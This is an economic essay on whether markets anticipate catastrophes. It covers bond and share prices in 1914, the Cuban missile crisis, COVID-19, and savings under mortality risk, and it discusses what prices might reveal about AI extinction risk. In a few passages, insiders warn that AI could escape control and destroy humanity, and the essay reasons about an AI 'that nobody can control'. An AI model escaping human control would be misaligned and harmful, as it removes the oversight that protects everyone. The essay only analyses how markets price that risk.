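Gavrilo Princip assassinated Archduke Franz Ferdinand of Austria-Hungary on 28 June 1914, and the great powers were at war by 4 August. Historians trace the war's origins back decades, yet Ferguson (2008), in *Earning from History?*, shows that investors in London, then the world's largest capital market, hardly reacted until the last week of July.

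| Government bond | Yield on 26 June | Yield on 24 July | Yield on 31 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain (consols) | 3.33% | 3.33% | 3.55% |
| Germany | 3.90% | 3.95% | 4.11% |
| Russia | 4.13% | 4.13% | 4.24% |
| Austria | 4.71% | 5.00% | 5.13% |

Austrian bond yields jumped in mid-July 1914, but consols, British bonds with no repayment date, yielded the same on 24 July as they had before the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand. Investors apparently feared a war in the Balkans but not one that would involve Britain.

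The calm in bond prices before the First World War is good evidence that investors did not fear the war that happened, but weaker evidence that they ruled out war altogether. By 1920 British government bonds had lost 46% of their value after inflation. If investors had foreseen a loss like that, a rise of ten percentage points in the chance of war would have pushed the yield on consols from 3.33% to 3.49%. If they had expected a short war and a loss of 10%, the same rise would have moved the yield only to 3.36%, a change too small to notice.

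By 31 July 1914 all the major stock exchanges had closed, and London's did not reopen until January. People went on trading bonds in the street. Judging by those prices, consols had lost 9.3% by the end of the year and Austrian bonds 23%.

Prices therefore moved late, but it is less clear that investors had been foolish. Crises over Morocco and the Balkans in the previous decade had ended without a general war, and investors who ignored them had been right. Ferguson argues that people knew a great war was possible but had no basis for estimating its probability. Hanedar, Göktan and İnce (2025) are less convinced that the war surprised investors. They conclude from falling bond prices that regional conflicts in Africa and the Balkans had led investors to begin anticipating major wars.

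Investors anticipated the Second World War much earlier than they had the First. German bonds fell in London almost from the day Hitler became chancellor in January 1933, and shares in the arms maker Vickers had risen fivefold by 1936. Investors were moving money out of London more than 18 months before the fighting began. But some who correctly expected war still chose the wrong protection. Those who followed the lessons of 1914 bought gold and American shares, which then did worse than British shares.

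### The Cuban missile crisis

On the evening of 22 October 1962, President Kennedy announced that the Soviet Union was building missile sites in Cuba and that he was willing to risk nuclear war to have them removed. Time magazine reported that the Dow Jones index had its biggest fall in four months the next day, and that gold reached its highest price of the year in London. But American shares lost a modest 2.63%, compared with 6.95% on a single day that May, and Treasury yields barely moved. *Armageddon and the Stock Market* (Burdekin and Siklos, 2020) also describes the effect on American, Canadian and Mexican shares as relatively limited at first glance.

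Ferguson thinks investors saw no point in reacting, because nobody could calculate what a nuclear war would do to a portfolio, and nobody would care about the portfolio afterwards. Investors also did not know that Soviet forces in Cuba already had tactical nuclear weapons, or that American bombers were on the highest alert short of war.

Finer (2021), in *No Shock Waves Through Wall Street?*, found evidence that investors considered the risk of nuclear attack during the Cuban Missile Crisis. He compared the stock returns of 601 listed companies by whether their headquarters were in the ten largest metropolitan areas, which military planners and the public considered likely targets. After adjusting for industry and other influences on returns, companies based in those areas returned 0.73 percentage points less than the others on the day after Kennedy's speech. Among larger companies, the gap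 was 0.99 points. The gap narrowed sharply on 9 November, after the US government published photographs of the Soviet Union removing its missiles.

Finer checked the result by assigning companies to cities at random 1,000 times, which very rarely produced so large a gap. He also repeated the comparison on other dates and found few days with a gap like that of 23 October. But big-city companies tended to do worse whenever the market fell, so part of the gap may be unrelated to the threat of bombing. And companies in states with many military targets did not do unusually badly, though there were only ten of them.

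Even if the whole gap reflects fear of nuclear war, it implies only a small rise in the perceived chance of war. If investors thought a war would wipe out companies based in the big cities and halve the value of the rest, a gap of 0.73 points would mean that the speech raised their estimate of the chance of war by about 1.5 percentage points.

Surveys from the time suggest much more fear. In tense periods, almost half of Americans thought a world war likely within five years, and most expected it to involve nuclear weapons. Finer used the answers of college graduates, who were more likely to own shares, to estimate a 9% chance that a crisis like this one would end in nuclear war. To reconcile that figure with the small fall in share prices, he had to assume that investors disliked risk much less than economists usually suppose. Otherwise, either investors underreacted or the people who set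 share prices were calmer than survey respondents.

Most people also did not see nuclear war as an extinction risk. In a 1963 survey, a majority of Americans thought the country could recover from one, so a share in a company far from any target might still have been worth owning. The study therefore shows that investors can price a disaster that has never happened, provided they expect some owners and companies to survive it.

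Prices moved at once in this case, but by so little that people still argue about whether investors were too calm. The peaceful ending does not settle the matter, because it may have been luck. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, later said that only luck had prevented a nuclear war.

### January and February 2020

COVID-19 is the best documented of the three cases, and the one in which the broad market looks most clearly mistaken. The S&P 500 closed at a record high on 19 February 2020, when the virus had already killed more than 2,000 people in China and reached several other countries. The index fell by more than 11% in the last week of February, according to *Coronavirus (COVID-19)* (Ampudia, Baumann and Fornari, 2020). It was down about 35% by late March.

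Some investors had reacted much earlier. *Feverish Stock Price Reactions to COVID-19* (Ramelli and Wagner, 2020) compared American companies within the same industry and found that those with more exposure to China were already falling behind while the index held steady. Between 2 January and 21 February, a company one standard deviation more exposed to China did 2.1 percentage points worse. A few of these effects appeared before 20 January, when Chinese authorities confirmed that people could catch the virus from each other. United Airlines was the first company to discuss the virus on a call with American investors, on 22 January.

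Option prices show more directly how much investors fear a crash. A put option lets its owner sell at a fixed price, so one with a price far below today's works as crash insurance. In *Pandemic Tail Risk*, Breugem, Corvino and colleagues (2024) measured the cost of this insurance for the S&P 500 and for nine sectors. The cost of insuring the whole index barely changed before the 2020 crash, but in early February the cost rose sharply for the sectors whose employees could least easily work from home. Investors seem to have anticipated social distancing before governments imposed it.

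*What Do Index Options Teach Us About COVID-19?* (Jackwerth, 2020) finds that even after share prices began to fall, the full impact of the crisis was visible in index options only on 16 March. *The Market Underappreciated the Risk of a Pandemic* (Cheng, April 2020) looks at contracts on the VIX, a measure of how much investors expect share prices to swing. On 2 March the VIX stood at 33, and traders were betting that it would drop to 26 by 18 March. A statistical forecast based on the VIX's history gave just over 30, and the actual figure was around 70.

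People who followed the news closely still disagree about whether investors should have acted sooner. In the comments on the essay by Chow and colleagues, one reader recalled that her household was discussing emergency supplies on 6 February, and thought markets had done substantially worse than the people around her. Another had joined a mid-January forecasting tournament in which only one participant thought the virus more likely than not to kill 10,000 people. A third pointed out that around 21 February, just as the selling began, several countries outside China first reported ten or more new cases in a day.

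On 12 February, an investor who saw a 20% chance of a 35% fall in the index should have been willing to pay about 7% less for it than one who saw no chance of such a fall. The index reached a record high a week later, which suggests that few investors saw such a risk. However, after enormous government support, the index was back above its February peak by August, so investors who held it throughout lost nothing, and the February price proved a much better forecast of the August price than of the March price.

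### How often calm is justified

People remember disasters that markets failed to anticipate more easily than feared disasters that never happened. Investors ignored many crises before 1914 and mostly ignored the confrontations over Berlin and Taiwan in the 1950s. Nobody has counted how often ignoring a crisis was the right decision, but an investor who sold whenever the news was frightening would probably have done badly.

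The economist Barry Eichengreen, commenting on Ferguson's paper, offered three explanations for why markets reacted so little to the risk of terrorism after 2001. The risk might have been small. Investors might have suffered from "disaster myopia", a tendency to discount the risk of a disaster more heavily the longer it has been since the last one. Or they might have judged the risk correctly while low interest rates and fast growth pushed prices up anyway. All three could apply to AI. Investors have no past AI catastrophe to remember, which should make myopia worse, and the AI boom is large enough to offset much of the effect of their fears on prices.

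### Fear of death and the wish to save

The argument that extinction risk raises interest rates assumes that people who expect to die sooner save less. Slemrod (1982) tested this assumption for the Cold War in *Post-War Capital Accumulation and the Threat of Nuclear War*. He found that Americans saved less when the threat of nuclear war was greater, but did not consider the result conclusive.

Slemrod then compared twenty rich countries in *Fear of Nuclear War and Intercountry Differences in the Rate of Saving*. For each additional 10% of the population that thought a world war likely, the private saving rate was 4.1 percentage points lower. That effect seems far too large. *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings* (Russett and Slemrod, 1992) cites Gallup polls in which the share of Americans who saw at least an even chance of world war within ten years fell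 from 52% in 1983 to 29% in 1989. On Slemrod's estimate, saving should have risen by about nine percentage points, but the household saving rate fell slightly. Countries differ in many ways that affect both saving and fear of war, and a sample of twenty is too small to separate the causes.

Russett and Slemrod used better evidence, from telephone surveys of individuals in 1990. People who feared war more saved less, even after the study controlled for their circumstances and personality. But a dislike of planning ahead might still explain both their low saving and their pessimistic survey answers.

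The rise in saving after AIDS treatment reached Malawi is more convincing evidence, because the treatment arrived at different times in different places. *The Impact of AIDS Treatment on Savings and Human Capital Investment* (Baranov and Kohler, 2014) found that the effect was particularly strong among people without HIV, who had gained nothing medically but now thought they were less likely to die young. The farming experiment in Malawi and the Huntington's study are consistent with this, though neither measured financial saving.

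None of this establishes an effect on market interest rates. Baranov and Kohler note that longer life expectancy could in theory raise or lower saving. Someone who expects to live longer has more old age to pay for, but may also work for longer and need less savings. Even if one person saves less because they expect to die, other people can still lend. A bank that receives fewer deposits in one Malawian district can raise money elsewhere, so the interest rate need not change.

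Extinction also differs from an individual death in its effect on debts. When a borrower dies, the lender can usually collect from the estate. If everyone dies, debts go unpaid, but no lender is left to bear the loss. A company deciding whether to borrow can therefore ignore extinction, because its profits and its debts would disappear together. It would want to borrow as much as before while savers wanted to lend less, so the interest rate should rise. This is a good theoretical argument, but studies of individual mortality cannot test it, because they don't cover a market in which all savers share the same fear.

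### What investors say about AI and extinction

In September 2026, shortly before Anthropic was due to sell shares, people inside the company warned publicly that AI could escape control and destroy humanity. For the Axios article *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries*, Peck (2026) asked investors and analysts whether this bothered them. Naveen Sarma, an analyst at S&P, answered "No" and said that whether a company might end civilization did not usually come up in meetings.

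Mandeep Singh of Bloomberg Intelligence thought the warnings might even help AI companies, because if AI is dangerous enough, companies and governments will have to buy it to defend themselves. Vickers shares rose in the 1930s for a similar reason, although the war investors anticipated was a disaster for almost everyone. The argument is reasonable for threats such as AI-assisted hacking, which customers can pay to reduce, but it fails for an AI that nobody can control, since buying more of it would not help. Governments might also respond to danger by restricting AI companies instead of hiring them. The investor Paul Kedrosky told Peck that some investors feared the White House would take a stake in Anthropic and dilute their own.

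Mark Malek, chief investment officer at Siebert, was much more worried about ordinary failures and cited CrowdStrike as an example. In July 2024 the security company released a faulty update that crashed millions of computers. Its shares lost over a third of their value within about two weeks but recovered by the end of the year.

The interviews suggest that extinction plays little part in how professionals value AI shares. This could be because a bet on extinction cannot pay, as argued earlier, or because they do not believe extinction will happen. However, a handful of interviews cannot show what investors in general believe. Rating agency analysts, for example, judge whether a company will repay its debts, and someone who thought extinction quite likely could do that job without mentioning it.

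### Risk disclosures and liability insurance

American law requires listed companies to describe the main risks of owning their shares. Microsoft and Alphabet have included AI among those risks since around 2018, warning that flawed or biased systems could harm their reputations or expose them to lawsuits. These warnings concern harm to the company and don't include probabilities. Lawyers write them partly to protect the company from later complaints that it failed to warn shareholders, so they have little reason to leave out even remote dangers. A warning about losing control of AI would therefore be weak evidence that managers expect it. The price investors pay after reading such warnings is more informative. Anthropic sold shares at a valuation of about $1.3 trillion two months after its own insiders spoke about extinction.

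Insurers have more reason to be careful, because they lose money when they underestimate a risk. Many business policies were written before generative AI and do not mention it, so an insurer might have to pay for AI damage it never considered. In late 2025 several large American insurers asked regulators for permission to exclude AI from some policies, and since January 2026 insurers have had standard wording for excluding generative AI from general liability cover. Specialist policies exist, but their payout limits are small relative to the size of the companies that need them. OpenAI reportedly had cover of up to about $300 million in 2025, which is 0.02% of investors' valuation of the company a year later.

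Insurers have reason to make these exclusions even if they do not expect a catastrophe. An insurer can afford 10,000 unrelated claims a year because it can predict roughly how many will arrive. But if one faulty model harms 10,000 customers on the same day, the simultaneous claims could bankrupt the insurer. Ordinary home insurance excludes war and nuclear accidents for much the same reason, although both are rare. An exclusion also leaves observers without a premium that would show how the insurer prices the risk.

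### Which prices could show which risk

The word "catastrophe" covers three risks that affect prices in different ways. An AI failure might cost one company a lot of money, a larger disaster might damage the whole economy, or AI might kill everyone.

| Risk | Prices that could reflect it | What greater fear should do | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure at one company | Its shares compared with its rivals', its bonds, its liability premiums | Lower the shares, make borrowing and insurance dearer | Customers may lose trust in its rivals as well |
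| Disaster that damages the economy | Put options on the index and on vulnerable industries, gold, safe bonds | Make options and gold dearer, lower bond yields | Fear of an ordinary crash moves the same prices |
| Extinction | Long-term safe bonds | Raise yields | Expected growth and government debt also raise yields |

Markets handle the first risk reasonably well, at least once something has gone wrong. CrowdStrike's shareholders lost money within days of its mistake. It is less clear how much investors allow for such failures beforehand, because an AI company's shares move so much for other reasons.

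Fear of a wider disaster would be hard to detect in option prices, even if many investors shared it. Suppose there is a 1% chance that an AI disaster halves the stock market within a year. An option to sell the index at 30% below today's price would then pay 20% of the index's current value, so the risk adds 0.2% of the index to the option's value, or perhaps 0.4% if people value money twice as much after a disaster. With fairly typical assumptions about volatility and interest rates, the standard formula already prices such an option at about 0.8%. Fear of AI could raise that price by half, but so could a bad month for the economy. The seller might also be unable to pay after a severe enough disaster.

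The method that Breugem and colleagues used for COVID-19 offers a better chance of detecting fear of an AI disaster. Researchers could compare the price of crash insurance for the industries a disaster would hit hardest, such as banks exposed to hacking, with the price for industries it would mostly spare. The early warning in 2020 was visible only in comparisons like this. Safe bonds show no sign of such fear so far, since real yields were close to 3% in late 2026. That is weak evidence, because heavy government borrowing could easily keep yields high despite a modest rush into bonds.

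The risk of extinction is even harder to detect in market prices, especially if extinction would come suddenly. A one-off 1% chance that everyone dies next month should lower the price of every safe bond by 1%. On a 30-year bond, that raises the yield by only about 0.03 percentage points, less than it moves on many ordinary days. On a four-week Treasury bill, the same risk would add about 13 percentage points to the annual yield, but central banks hold short-term rates close to a target, so much of that rise might not appear.

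Long-term bonds can reflect only a risk that investors expect to last for years, and even an alarming risk would raise yields only modestly. A 25% chance of extinction spread evenly over thirty years is just under 1% a year. That would add about one percentage point to the 30-year real yield, which has risen by more than that since before the pandemic.
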